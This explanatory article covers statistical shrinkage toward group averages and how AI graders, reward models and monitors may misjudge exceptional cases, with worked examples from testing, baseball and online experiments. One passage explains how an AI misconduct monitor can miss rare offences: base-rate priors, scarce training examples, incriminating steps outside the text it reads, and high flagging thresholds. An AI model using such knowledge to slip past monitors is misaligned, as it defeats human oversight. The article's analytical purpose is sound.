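# When AI evaluators shrink individuals toward group averages and misjudge genuine outliers

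## What does it mean to shrink a score toward a group average?

Shrinkage is a statistical method for estimating many similar quantities at once, such as the skill of every teacher in a school district or the merit of every essay in a pile. The statistician moves each observed score part of the way toward the group average. This reduces the total error, but it predictably makes the estimates too low for the few members of the group who really are very good and too high for the few who really are very bad. Educational testers had a formula for shrinkage by 1947.

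An evaluator is any person, formula or model that assigns a score or verdict to a case. Shrinkage now matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems work as evaluators: they mark essays, rate the answers of other AI systems and watch those systems for misconduct. An evaluator that pulled every judgement toward the average would misjudge brilliant answers and serious offences, which are often the cases where a mistake matters most.

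### A candidate who scores 80

Suppose that the candidates for a post take a test, and that the group average is 50. Their true values, meaning the ability that the test is there to measure, have a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them lie between 40 and 60. The test also has measurement noise: random error from lucky guesses, bad nights and careless marking. Its standard deviation is 10 as well. One candidate scores 80. The standard estimate of that candidate's true value is

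estimate = average + (1 − B) × (score − average)

where B, the shrinkage factor, is

B = noise variance / (noise variance + true variance).

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so B = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. Shrinkage removes half of the 30 points between the score and the average, so the estimate is 65. A better test, with a noise standard deviation of 5, gives B = 25 / 125 = 0.2 and an estimate of 74. B ranges from 0, which leaves the score unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the group average.

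| Standard deviation of the noise | B | Estimate for a score of 80 | Uncertainty left (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 78.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 74 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 65 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 56 | 8.9 |

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, derive the formula from the assumption that true values and noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Testing specialists know the same rule in a form that Truman Kelley published in 1947, which Brennan and Lee (2022) quote in *Correcting for Bias*. Kelley's version weights the score by the test's reliability and the group average by one minus the reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values, so it equals 1 − B.

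An evaluator rarely knows the true variance in advance, but can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance, because observed scores vary through both real differences and noise. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, do this for schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, where they estimate how much each school adds to its pupils' test scores. For elementary schools, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error (the usual measure of noise) of 0.052. For middle schools, the figures are 0.153 and 0.035. A crude calculation from these figures puts B at about 0.18 for the elementary schools and 0.05 for the middle schools. The group average and the true variance together make up the group prior, which is what one believes about a case from knowing only its group.

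When noise differs from case to case, as it often does, shrinkage can change the ranking as well as the scores. Efron and Morris applied the method to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities of El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate had 29% more cases than expected for its residents' ages, but that figure was very noisy, so B was 0.88 and the estimate fell to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate was 21% above expectation with little noise, so its B was 0.10 and its estimate was 19%. After shrinkage, the second city ranked first and the original leader ranked twelfth. When every case has the same noise, as in the example of the candidates, the order doesn't change.

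### Luck, and regression to the mean

A candidate who scores 80 gets an estimate of 65 because most people with scores that high are good candidates who were also lucky. A true value of 80 is three standard deviations above the average, and only about one candidate in 740 reaches it. Scores of 80 or more are much more common, because noise spreads the scores out. In a group of 1,000, about 17 candidates would get one. If someone scores exactly 80, the chance that their true value is 80 or higher is about one in sixty.

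If all the candidates who scored 80 took a second, equally noisy test, they would average 65, because their ability would be the same but the good luck that raised their first scores would not, on average, repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean and usually describe it as the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the second time. Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms* that no second test is necessary. They treat regression to the mean as a property of the relation between a measurement and the true value, so even with a single measurement, the true value is probably nearer the average than the measurement is.

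Their own case shows how ignoring it can mislead researchers. Spacecraft far upstream of the Earth measure the solar wind, and for decades the Earth's magnetic response seemed to level off when the wind was strongest. Physicists produced ten theories to explain the limit. Sivadas and colleagues attribute it to noise: the most extreme readings were higher than the wind that reached the Earth, so the response looked too weak. When they correct for the noise, the response rises in a straight line as far as the data go, and extreme storms could have twice the impact researchers had thought.

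A genuine outlier has a true value far from the group average, while a lucky or unlucky case only appears to. Hull and Kolesár ask whether a teacher with a poor estimate is underperforming or got a bad draw. The score alone can't show which, and the formula gives the same estimate in both cases. For candidates who score 80, the estimate of 65 is right on average, but candidates whose true value is 80 have scores that average 80 and estimates that average 65, which is 15 points too low. Much of the argument about shrinkage comes from people who consider only one of these facts. At the other end, candidates whose true value is 20 receive estimates that average 35. Hull and Kolesár accept this bias against true outliers because the reduction in noise across the whole group outweighs it.

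### How a model can shrink without an instruction to do so

An evaluator can shrink scores toward a group average even if nobody programs the formula into it. Developers often train models by penalizing squared error, and the prediction that minimizes this penalty is the conditional average, which is the average true value of all the cases that look alike on the available evidence. Suppose a model cannot tell ten essays apart, and nine deserve 60 while one deserves 90. Giving them all 60 produces a total squared error of 900. Giving them all their average, 63, reduces the total to 810, the lowest any single mark can achieve, but leaves the best essay 27 points below what it deserves.

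Conditional averages also vary less than the true values do. Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024) explain in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* that the variance of the best predictions equals the variance of the true values minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the evidence. For the candidates, the true variance is 100 and the remaining uncertainty is 50, so the estimates have a variance of 50. In standard deviations, the raw scores spread by 14.1, the true values by 10 and the estimates by 7.1. *Posterior Average Effects* (2019), a paper on estimating the distribution of qualities such as teachers' skill, makes the general point that raw estimates spread too widely and shrunken ones too narrowly.

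*Optimal Linear Interpolation under Differential Information* (2026) notes that most machine-learning tasks amount to approximating a conditional average, so the argument applies widely. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) give an example in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. They trained neural networks to predict wealth, on an index from 0 to 100, from satellite images of some 69,000 survey sites in 30 African countries. On sites the networks had not seen, predictions rose by only 0.79 points for each point of real wealth, a slope of 0.79. The networks overestimated wealth in poor places and underestimated it in rich ones. If the predictions were exact conditional averages, the slope would equal the share of variance the model explains, which was 0.74 to 0.76 here, so the result is close to what the theory predicts. Pettersson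 and colleagues also trained networks with an added penalty for bias in any fifth of the wealth range, which raised the slope to 0.99 but lowered the share of variance explained to between 0.67 and 0.70.

*Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) states that this reasoning applies only if the trained model actually predicts the conditional average and the evidence leaves some uncertainty. If the model has all the relevant information, its predictions don't shrink toward the group average.

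### Graders, reward models and monitors

AI evaluators meet those conditions to different degrees. An AI grader is a language model or other AI system that marks work against a scale or rubric, a practice researchers often call "LLM-as-a-judge". Some developers train graders on squared error. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and proves that the conditional average also gives the highest possible correlation with the correct marks. Stretching or squeezing the conditional average leaves that correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show that a grader has kept the extremes apart.

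Most people prompt a general-purpose language model for a mark, which is different from shrinking a score. *TRACT* (2025) explains that ordinary text generation aims for the most likely answer, and the most likely mark need not be the average one. Suppose a model puts a 40% chance on a mark of 5, 30% on 4, 20% on 3 and 10% on 2. The average is 4, but the most likely mark is 5. A prompted model may still give marks near the middle, for instance because those marks are the most common and the model defaults to them when it has little evidence, but it would not be following the shrinkage formula.

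A reward model scores responses so that developers can train another model toward higher scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. For example, a lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88%. This rule doesn't involve a group average or a squared error, so the conditional-average argument alone is not enough to make the case for shrinkage in reward models.

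A monitor is an automated system that reads an AI's outputs or actions and flags misconduct. It typically produces a suspicion score, which its operator turns into a verdict, flagged or not, by choosing a threshold. Above that threshold, the case goes to a human or the system stops.

### Three things that look like shrinkage

When any of these evaluators misjudges an exceptional case, shrinkage is one possible explanation. Score compression, typicality bias and the failure to detect rare events can produce similar errors, but they need different fixes. An error should therefore be called shrinkage only if the evidence shows that shrinkage caused it.

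Score compression means that a grader's scores are spread more narrowly than the reference scores. The term doesn't specify a cause. On average, the twelve language-model graders tested in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) overrated the weakest essays and underrated the strongest, and *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found compression in every model it examined. The models might be shrinking uncertain scores. They might equally tend to avoid the ends of a scale regardless of the evidence, which *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) treats as a central tendency effect.

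A grader can also appear to shrink scores because the reference scores contain errors. Suppose a grader knows every candidate's true value exactly, and we compare it with the noisy test. It would give an average of 65 to the candidates whom the test scored at 80, so it would seem to underrate them by 15 points despite making no errors. Regression to the mean runs in both directions whenever two sets of scores correlate imperfectly, as *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* points out in a discussion of genetic measurements. This may explain why *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found the opposite pattern in ratings of social bias in chatbot answers, where the human scores were compressed relative to the AI judge's.

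Typicality bias is a preference for familiar or probable text beyond what its quality warrants. The name comes from research into why chatbots write less varied prose than the models they are built on, which traced part of the difference to human raters' preference for familiar text. Some AI judges show a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which a judge's apparent preference for its own writing turned out to be a preference for any text it could easily predict. Reward models may also favour the recognizable styles of particular chatbots, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). Unlike shrinkage, which depends on uncertainty, typicality bias depends on the wording. It can therefore push a bland, familiar answer well above its true value and away from the group average, and a longer or clearer sample of the same unusual writing would not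 necessarily remove it. The definition includes "beyond what its quality warrants" because improbable text often is worse. Raising the randomness of a language model's output, for example, adds more incoherence than novelty.

A monitor may look for misconduct that has a very low base rate, meaning that it is rare in the group a case belongs to. That low base rate can act as a group prior and lower the suspicion score of a guilty case, which would be shrinkage in the proper sense. But a monitor can also miss misconduct because its developers had almost no examples to train it on, or because the incriminating step never appeared in the text it read. The score may also be sound but the threshold too high. An operator who flags only cases above 0.9 to limit false alarms will miss a real offence that scored 0.8.

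## Why does shrinkage help on average and hurt the exceptional?

The estimate of 65 for a candidate who scores 80 depends on a group prior in which true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator without such a prior can still improve on the raw scores if it measures three or more quantities. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that some method then has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are.

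### Stein's paradox

James and Stein published a simple version of the method in 1961. Suppose the evaluator measures each of k true values once. The noise is normal, independent from case to case, and has the same known variance. The method has three steps.

1. Choose a target, which can be any fixed number, and add up the squared distances of the scores from it. Call the sum S.
2. Calculate B = (k − 2) × noise variance / S.
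3. Move every score toward the target by the fraction B of its distance.

This is the ordinary shrinkage formula, except that B is calculated from the scores themselves. If the scores vary little more than noise alone would cause, S is small and B is close to 1. If they vary far more, B is close to 0. Evaluators usually cap B at 1, because a larger value would move the scores past the target. They also tend to use the group's own average as the target, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 and requires at least four cases.

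*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) uses the example of ten New York hospitals that performed heart bypass operations in 1992. Each hospital has an index of how well its patients did, scaled so that the state average is about 0 and the noise variance is 1. S is 11.62, so B is 8 / 11.62, or 0.688. Shrinkage lowers the best hospital's index from 2.05 to 0.64 and raises the worst one's from −2.15 to −0.67. Morris and Lysy estimate that the total expected squared error drops from 10 to 4.5.

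*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a chapter from a textbook by the statistician Bradley Efron, gives a short proof. With raw scores, the expected total squared error is k × noise variance. With the James–Stein method it is

k × noise variance − (k − 2)² × (noise variance)² × (the average of 1/S).

For three or more quantities, the part after the minus sign is always positive, so the total is lower. The same algebra shows why shrinkage needs at least three. Suppose the evaluator replaces k − 2 in the formula for B with another constant, c. The total then changes in proportion to c² − 2c(k − 2). The first term is the error added by moving the scores, and the second is the error removed by pulling in scores that noise has spread too widely. With ten quantities, any c between 0 and 16 lowers the total, and 8 lowers it most. With two quantities, the second term is zero, so any c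 other than 0 raises the total.

Estimating B from the scores adds little error compared with knowing it. For ten quantities whose true variance equals the noise variance, raw scores have an expected total error of 10 times the noise variance. An evaluator who knew the true variance could reduce that to 5 times, and the James–Stein method reduces it to 6.

Statisticians call the result a paradox because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss a case in which someone estimates the batting ability of 18 baseball players together with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, and the 19 figures average about 27%, the method moves the estimate for foreign cars below 40%, which implies that more than 60% are domestic. But if the evaluator had instead recorded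 that 60% of the cars were domestic, the method would have moved that figure below 60%. The two answers contradict each other, yet either way of recording the data lowers the expected total error. The theorem is only about that total, so it gives no reason to think that the new estimate for cars is better than the old one.

The James–Stein theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement in any particular case. Morris and Lysy explain that when there is just one quantity to estimate, no method beats the raw score at every possible true value. Some hospitals may therefore have a larger expected error after shrinkage, and the theorem guarantees only that the total expected error across all hospitals falls. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would agree to give every hospital's errors equal weight, since a mistake about a children's hospital, or about a hospital far from any other medical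 centre, could matter more. If some errors matter much more than others, the James–Stein method is no longer guaranteed to reduce the total expected error once each error is weighted by its importance.

### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known demonstration uses batting averages from the 1970 baseball season. A batting average is the share of official attempts that end in a hit, so .400 means 40%. Efron and Morris took the averages of 18 major-league players after 45 attempts each and used them to predict how they would do in the rest of the season. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh, who had been exceptionally good in earlier seasons, because they expected shrinkage to do worst with an extreme player. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 attempts on 26 April or 3 May.

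Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages so that the noise variance was about 1 for every player. B was 0.791, so roughly four-fifths of the variation among the players looked like luck. On the new scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, a reduction of 71%. Three years earlier, the statistician John Tukey had told a conference that such methods would reduce error by no more than 10% in practice. Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

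| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Clemente was one of the three players whose raw average was the better predictor. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) uses the term "Clemente problem" for cases where a low total error hides bad estimates of the people who are really unusual. The shrunken estimates predicted that Clemente's batting average would be only 4 thousandths higher than Frank Robinson's, but it ended up 48 thousandths higher.

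Clemente's season is weak evidence of harm, though. The raw average was 54 thousandths too high and the shrunken prediction was 56 thousandths too low, so the errors were nearly equal. Without the rescaling, Efron's prediction from the same data is .294, which is slightly closer to the truth than the raw average. Clemente had been lucky as well as good, so the raw average predicted poorly too.

Shrinkage helped in Thurman Munson's case. He hit only .178 at first and .316 afterwards, the second-best figure in the group. Both methods made their largest error on him, but shrinkage cut it from 138 thousandths to 72. He was a good hitter who had started badly, so the pull toward the average happened to be in the right direction. The effect of shrinkage on an exceptional player in a single season therefore depends on that player's luck, and measuring its effect on exceptional people in general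 requires averaging over that luck.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten known true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. The simulation drew noisy scores for all ten a thousand times. Shrinkage improved the estimates for each of the first nine and reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but the outlier's average squared error rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

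### One person's expected error

A short calculation shows who gains and who loses. Take a person whose true value is a distance d above the group average. The score is the true value plus noise, and shrinkage keeps the fraction 1 − B of the score's distance from the average. The estimate therefore misses the true value by

(1 − B) × noise − B × d.

Noise is zero on average, so when we square this and average over all the luck the person might have had, the result is

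expected squared error = (1 − B)² × noise variance + B² × d².

The first part is the noise left after shrinkage, which is the same for everyone and smaller than in a raw score. The second part is the squared bias, which is zero for an average person and quadruples each time the distance from the average doubles.

A raw score has an expected squared error equal to the noise variance. Setting the two errors equal gives d² = noise variance × (2 − B) / B. If B has its usual value, noise variance / (noise variance + true variance), this simplifies to

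break-even distance = √(noise variance + 2 × true variance).

For the candidates, both variances are 100, so the break-even distance is √300, or 17.3 points. On average, shrinkage reduces the error for anyone whose true value lies between 32.7 and 67.3 and increases it for anyone further out.

| True value | Average estimate | Expected squared error after shrinkage | Expected squared error of the raw score |
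|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 60 | 55 | 50 | 100 |
| 67.3 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 60 | 125 | 100 |
| 80 | 65 | 250 | 100 |
| 90 | 70 | 425 | 100 |

In a normally distributed group, 8.3% of people are beyond the break-even distance. Shrinkage raises their average squared error from 100 to about 143 and lowers everyone else's from 100 to about 42. The average for the whole group falls from 100 to 50. A candidate with a true value of 80 has an average squared error of 250, of which 225 comes from the 15-point bias and 25 from noise. A candidate at 20 has the same error, but the bias is in that person's favour.

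With a more precise test, shrinkage hurts more people, but by less. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the break-even distance falls to 15 points, and shrinkage increases the expected squared error for 13.4% of the group. For a candidate at 80, the error rises from 25 to 52. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, shrinkage increases the error for only 1.4% of the group, but for a candidate at 80 the error rises from 400 to 592.

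This calculation treats B as fixed, but in the James–Stein method an extreme score increases S, which lowers B for everyone and limits the harm. Efron and Morris calculate that one person's expected error can reach about k/4 times that of the raw score, or 4.6 times in a group of 18. The limit rises with group size because a single outlier among thousands hardly affects S.

### Seventeen experiments at Facebook

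Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, looked for the same pattern in commercial data. Facebook used messages at the top of users' News Feeds to ask them to do things like update an email address or start a charity fundraiser. Between April and June 2017, it ran 17 experiments on these messages, each comparing 3 to 72 versions, or "arms", with different wording, pictures and buttons. The outcome was the share of users who took the requested action. More than 20 million people took part.

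Nobody knows the true effect of each arm, so Dimmery and colleagues treated the measured results as the truth and simulated new experiments with a fifth as many users. Shrinking the raw estimates didn't increase the mean squared error in any experiment. The error fell by about 10% in most experiments, by about 50% in two, and by around 15% on average. Experiments with as few as ten arms got almost the full benefit.

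The error fell for 85% of the individual arms, and only extreme arms tended to lose. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100, also missed it most often for those arms. When the group prior is correct, shrinkage reduces the average error by exactly the fraction B, so a reduction of 15% suggests a B of about 0.15. In a normal group with that B, the break-even formula predicts that 86% of cases gain, which is close to the observed 85%. The agreement is partly luck, since B differed between experiments and the true effects weren't normally distributed. The sample size also favored shrinkage. Using a fifth of the users multiplies the noise variance by five, so the gains at full size would have been smaller.

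### The case for the biased estimate

A candidate whose true value is 80 can reasonably complain about an estimate that averages 65. The usual reply is that the evaluator sees only scores, and that the people who score 80 have an average true value of 65.

Vassend and colleagues explain the disagreement with two lines on a graph that has scores along the bottom and true values up the side. The first line, which shrunken estimates follow, gives the average true value for each score. In the example of the candidates, it rises by half a point for every point of score. The second line, which raw scores follow, gives the average score for each true value, and that average rises one point for every point of true value. The first line is the relevant one for an evaluator, who has a score and wants to know the true value. The bias against outliers appears only when someone groups people by true value,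 which requires information the evaluator doesn't have.

Some statisticians still object to shrinkage. Vassend and colleagues cite Aris Spanos, who would reject any biased estimator because estimation is meant to find the true value, and using a biased method means giving up on that from the start. They answer that no method finds the exact true value from limited data, so it is reasonable to choose the one with the smaller expected error. But they accept that the choice depends on what the evaluator wants.

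Shrinkage also helps when evaluators pick out their best cases, whose raw scores are usually too high. Efron points out that an estimate based on a correct prior needs no further adjustment for this selection. In a prostate cancer study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes, the gene with the highest score, 5.29, had an estimated true value of 4.11. If the prior is right, 4.11 remains the best estimate even though the researchers noticed the gene only because it had the highest score. Efron is less sure how far this holds when researchers estimate the prior from the same data.

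All of this requires the prior to be right, and its shape can be wrong. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, returns to the prostate data. Most of the genes probably have nothing to do with the disease, while a few may matter a great deal, so a normal distribution describes them badly. The James–Stein method calculates one B for all the genes, about 0.78, and the thousands of irrelevant ones largely determine it. This shrinks a score of 4 to 0.90. When Efron estimates the shape of the distribution from the data, the same score gives 2.56, and a related calculation gives an 80% chance that the true value is at least 2. A researcher looking for true values of at least 2 would discard the gene on the first estimate and follow it up on the second.

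The group used for the prior can also include people who don't belong together. Baseball fans knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was better than most of the other 17 players, but the method didn't use that information. In Efron's view, Clemente's estimate relied too much on the other players' results. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Perez (2026) attribute the excessive shrinkage to the combination of squared error and a normal prior, which moves every player's estimate the same fraction of the distance to the average. They argue that assuming a wider spread of ability wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also reduce the shrinkage for ordinary players. Other estimators shrink ordinary scores but leave extreme ones mostly unchanged.

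Even with a correct prior, whether the bias against outliers is acceptable depends partly on the evaluator's goal. Vassend and colleagues imagine two people estimating the same three quantities from the same data. The one who wants the smallest total error should shrink the estimates, while the one who cares about each quantity for its own sake should keep the raw scores. They conclude that choosing between these goals is a practical decision that the evidence can't settle.

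That conclusion is right for the cars in Chicago, but it overrates raw scores when the cases form a real group. If the candidates come from a population with a known average and spread, 65 is the best guess for someone who scores 80, even if that person is the only one the evaluator cares about. This follows from what is known about people like the candidate and doesn't depend on reducing total error. The objection that shrinkage hurts outliers is stronger when the evaluator's job is to find them, or when overlooking one does far more harm than misjudging somebody ordinary.

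### Rankings and cut-offs

When all candidates' scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking. An evaluator who hires the top five will therefore hire the same five with or without shrinkage, however badly the estimates understate their ability.

Shrinkage can even help find the best case if the evaluator can keep testing. Dimmery and colleagues simulated experiments that ran in stages, with more users going to the arms that seemed most likely to be the best. With raw estimates, an arm that did well by chance could attract too many users early on. Shrinkage kept several good arms in contention for longer. It often sent fewer users to the best arm at first, but by the end it typically sent 5% to 10% more, and in some experiments 30% to 40% more. Dimmery and colleagues therefore think the benefits justify the larger errors on extreme arms. Those errors were tolerable in their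 experiments because further data reduced the noise, and with it the shrinkage, but this correction isn't available when a candidate takes only one test.

Shrinkage can exclude most qualified candidates when an employer uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose the employer wants people whose true value is above 70, which is 2.3% of the group. Shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of 7.1, so only 0.23% of them exceed 70. A candidate needs a score above 90 to get an estimate above 70, and someone whose true value is 80 has a 16% chance of scoring that high.

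Raw scores have the opposite problem. Their standard deviation is 14.1, so 7.9% of them exceed 70, but most of those candidates are not truly above 70. The table gives rounded expected results for 10,000 candidates, about 228 of whom are truly above 70.

| Rule | Candidates who pass | Rightly | Wrongly | Good candidates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score above 70 | 787 | 145 | 642 | 83 |
| Shrunken estimate above 70 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 213 |

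The second rule makes far fewer mistakes, 222 against 725. It makes the fewest possible if both kinds of mistake count equally, because it passes a candidate only when the person is more likely than not to be above 70. But an employer who rejected everyone would make only 228 mistakes. When the people a rule is meant to find are rare, it can make few mistakes overall and still miss almost all of those people.

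The trouble comes from applying a cut-off meant for true values to estimates, which vary less than true values do. The employer should instead choose a cut-off based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a good candidate is nine times as bad as passing a poor one, the employer should pass anyone with more than a 10% chance of being above 70, which means an estimate above about 61 or a raw score above about 72. An employer who wants to pass 2.3% of the candidates can set the cut-off at 64.1 for the estimates or 78.3 for the raw scores, and will choose the same people either way. Stretching the estimates to restore their spread would also let more candidates pass a cut-off of 70.

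Unequal noise can reverse the order of two candidates, as it did with the cities in El Salvador. Suppose the first scores 80 on the usual test and gets the estimate of 65, while the second scores 72 on the more precise test, for which B is 0.2. The second candidate's estimate is 67.6, which is higher than the first's.

Stein's guarantee doesn't help here. Morris and Lysy show that when noise varies substantially, a method that beats the raw scores for every possible set of true values may have to shrink the noisiest scores least, even though it should shrink them most. They recommend giving up that guarantee and assuming that the true values come from a common distribution, as the formula for the candidates does.

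On that assumption, the second candidate has a 62% chance of having the higher true value, so the new order is justified if the question is who is probably better. But an employer looking for someone exceptional should prefer the first candidate, whose noisier test leaves more room for a very high true value. The first candidate has a 1.7% chance of being above 80, compared with 0.3% for the second.

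## Can a scoring rule use the group and still spare the outlier?

A scoring rule can protect an exceptional candidate by limiting how far shrinkage moves any score. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed this in 1971, before their work on baseball, and called it "limited translation". The limit is most clearly needed when an evaluator is searching for something rare. In *Rejoinder* (2010), Efron imagines a trial of drugs instead of batters, where it would be harder to accept lowering the top score from .400 to .294, as shrinkage did to Clemente's batting average.

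### Capping the adjustment

In ordinary shrinkage, the adjustment is B times the score's distance from the group average, so it keeps growing as scores become more extreme. Efron and Morris keep this adjustment near the average but stop it from growing once it reaches a cap. For a score above the average,

estimate = score − the smaller of (B × distance from the average) and the cap.

For a score below the average, the evaluator adds the adjustment instead.

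In the candidate example, the average is 50 and B is 0.5. A cap of one standard deviation of the noise limits each adjustment to 10 points. A score of 70 still moves down 10 points to 60. A score of 80 moves down 10 points to 70, instead of 15 points to 65. A score of 90 becomes 80 instead of 70. The cap changes the estimate only for the 16% of candidates who score below 30 or above 70.

The table compares the expected squared errors.

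| True value | Raw score | Ordinary shrinkage | Capped shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 25 | 28 |
| 60 | 100 | 50 | 56 |
| 70 | 100 | 125 | 123 |
| 80 | 100 | 250 | 178 |
| 90 | 100 | 425 | 197 |

Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, prove that the expected squared error under this rule never exceeds the noise variance plus the square of the cap, which is 200 here. Under ordinary shrinkage, this error has no upper limit.

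If the normal prior is right, the cap makes estimates less accurate on average. People who score 80 then have an average true value of 65, so an estimate of 70 is 5 points too high on average. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) shows how to calculate the loss of accuracy across the whole group. The fraction of shrinkage's benefit lost to the cap depends only on how many standard deviations from the average a score must be before the cap takes effect. For the candidates, that distance is 1.41 standard deviations of the scores and the fraction is about 6%, so the average squared error across the group rises from 50 to about 53.

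Like ordinary shrinkage, a cap doesn't change the order of equally noisy scores, but it can affect who passes if an employer uses a fixed cut-off. With the earlier cut-off of 70, capped shrinkage passes about 170 of 10,000 candidates. These include 62 of the 228 who are truly above 70, compared with only 14 under ordinary shrinkage, but the other 166 still fail.

### The cap in the baseball data

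Efron and Morris tried two caps on their 18 players. The tighter cap kept each estimate within 0.68 noise standard deviations of the player's raw average, whereas ordinary shrinkage had moved Clemente by 1.56. In theory, this cap keeps 80% of the benefit of shrinkage and cuts the largest expected error for any one player from 4.60 times that of the raw average to 1.52 times. It predicted .351 for Clemente, close to the .346 he achieved, but the group's total squared error was 5.83, compared with 5.01 for ordinary shrinkage. The looser cap predicted .334 for Clemente and reduced the total to 4.49.

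Both caps worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, the good hitter who had started badly. The tighter one limited the helpful pull toward the average and lowered his prediction from .244 to .218, although he went on to hit .316. Efron and Morris note that limiting the adjustment increased the largest error in the group, which was Munson's, even though it lowers the largest expected error. The rule limits the adjustment for any extreme score, whether the score reflects luck or ability.

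### Priors that expect outliers

An evaluator can get similar behaviour without a cap by changing the group prior. Under a normal prior, true values far from the average are very unlikely, so the evaluator attributes much of a very high score to luck. A heavy-tailed prior gives such values a higher probability. Pericchi and Perez compare the normal prior with two heavy-tailed ones, scaling all three so that the middle half of the true values covers the same range.

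For the candidates, that range is about 43 to 57. Under the double exponential prior, the chance of a true value further than a given distance from the average halves with every 6.7 points of extra distance. Under the Cauchy prior it falls much more slowly, and far from the average, doubling the distance only halves the chance. The normal prior puts about one candidate in 1,000 above 80, the double exponential prior 23 and the Cauchy prior 70. With normal noise as before, the three priors give these estimates:

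| Score | Normal prior | Double exponential prior | Cauchy prior | Capped shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 55 |
| 70 | 60 | 61.4 | 60.9 | 60 |
| 80 | 65 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 70 |
| 90 | 70 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 80 |
| 100 | 75 | 89.7 | 95.5 | 90 |

The double exponential prior behaves almost exactly like the cap, because its adjustment levels off at about 10 points. The Cauchy prior's adjustment gradually falls toward zero for scores far from the group average. It is 9.1 points for a score of 70 but only 4.5 for a score of 100, since a score that far out is more likely to come from a genuine outlier than from 50 points of luck. Near the average, both heavy-tailed priors shrink scores slightly more than the normal prior does.

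Pericchi and Perez show that an evaluator can reach the same estimates by keeping the normal prior and counting some errors more heavily. Suppose that each squared error is multiplied by a weight that depends on the person's true value. The best estimate is then

estimate = average of (weight × true value) / average of the weight,

where both averages run over the true values that the person might have, given the score. If the weight is the Cauchy density divided by the normal density, multiplying it by the normal prior cancels the normal density and leaves the Cauchy one. The estimates are therefore identical to those from a Cauchy prior with ordinary squared error.

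An estimate of 71.3 for a score of 80 can therefore reflect either of two opinions. One evaluator may believe that very able candidates are fairly common. Another may accept the normal prior, under which candidates who score 80 have an average true value of 65, but think that mistakes about exceptional people do more harm. This second evaluator would have to count an error about a candidate whose true value is 80 about 4 times as heavily as an error about an average candidate, and an error about a candidate at 90 about 80 times as heavily. Many employers might accept the factor of 4, but the factor of 80 is hard to defend. The weights are also symmetrical, so errors about someone whose true value is 10 count just as heavily, even though the employer has no intention of hiring that person.

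The results for the 18 players are mixed. When the average and spread are estimated as Efron and Morris did, the prediction for Clemente rises from .290 under the normal prior to .304 under the double exponential and .314 under the Cauchy. The group's mean squared error falls by 1% under the double exponential and 5% under the Cauchy. Pericchi and Perez conclude that heavy tails improve predictions for both the exceptional player and the group. But the Cauchy prior's improvement for the group depends entirely on Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included. Without him, its total squared error would have been about 6% higher than the normal prior's, mainly because its prediction for Munson was worse.

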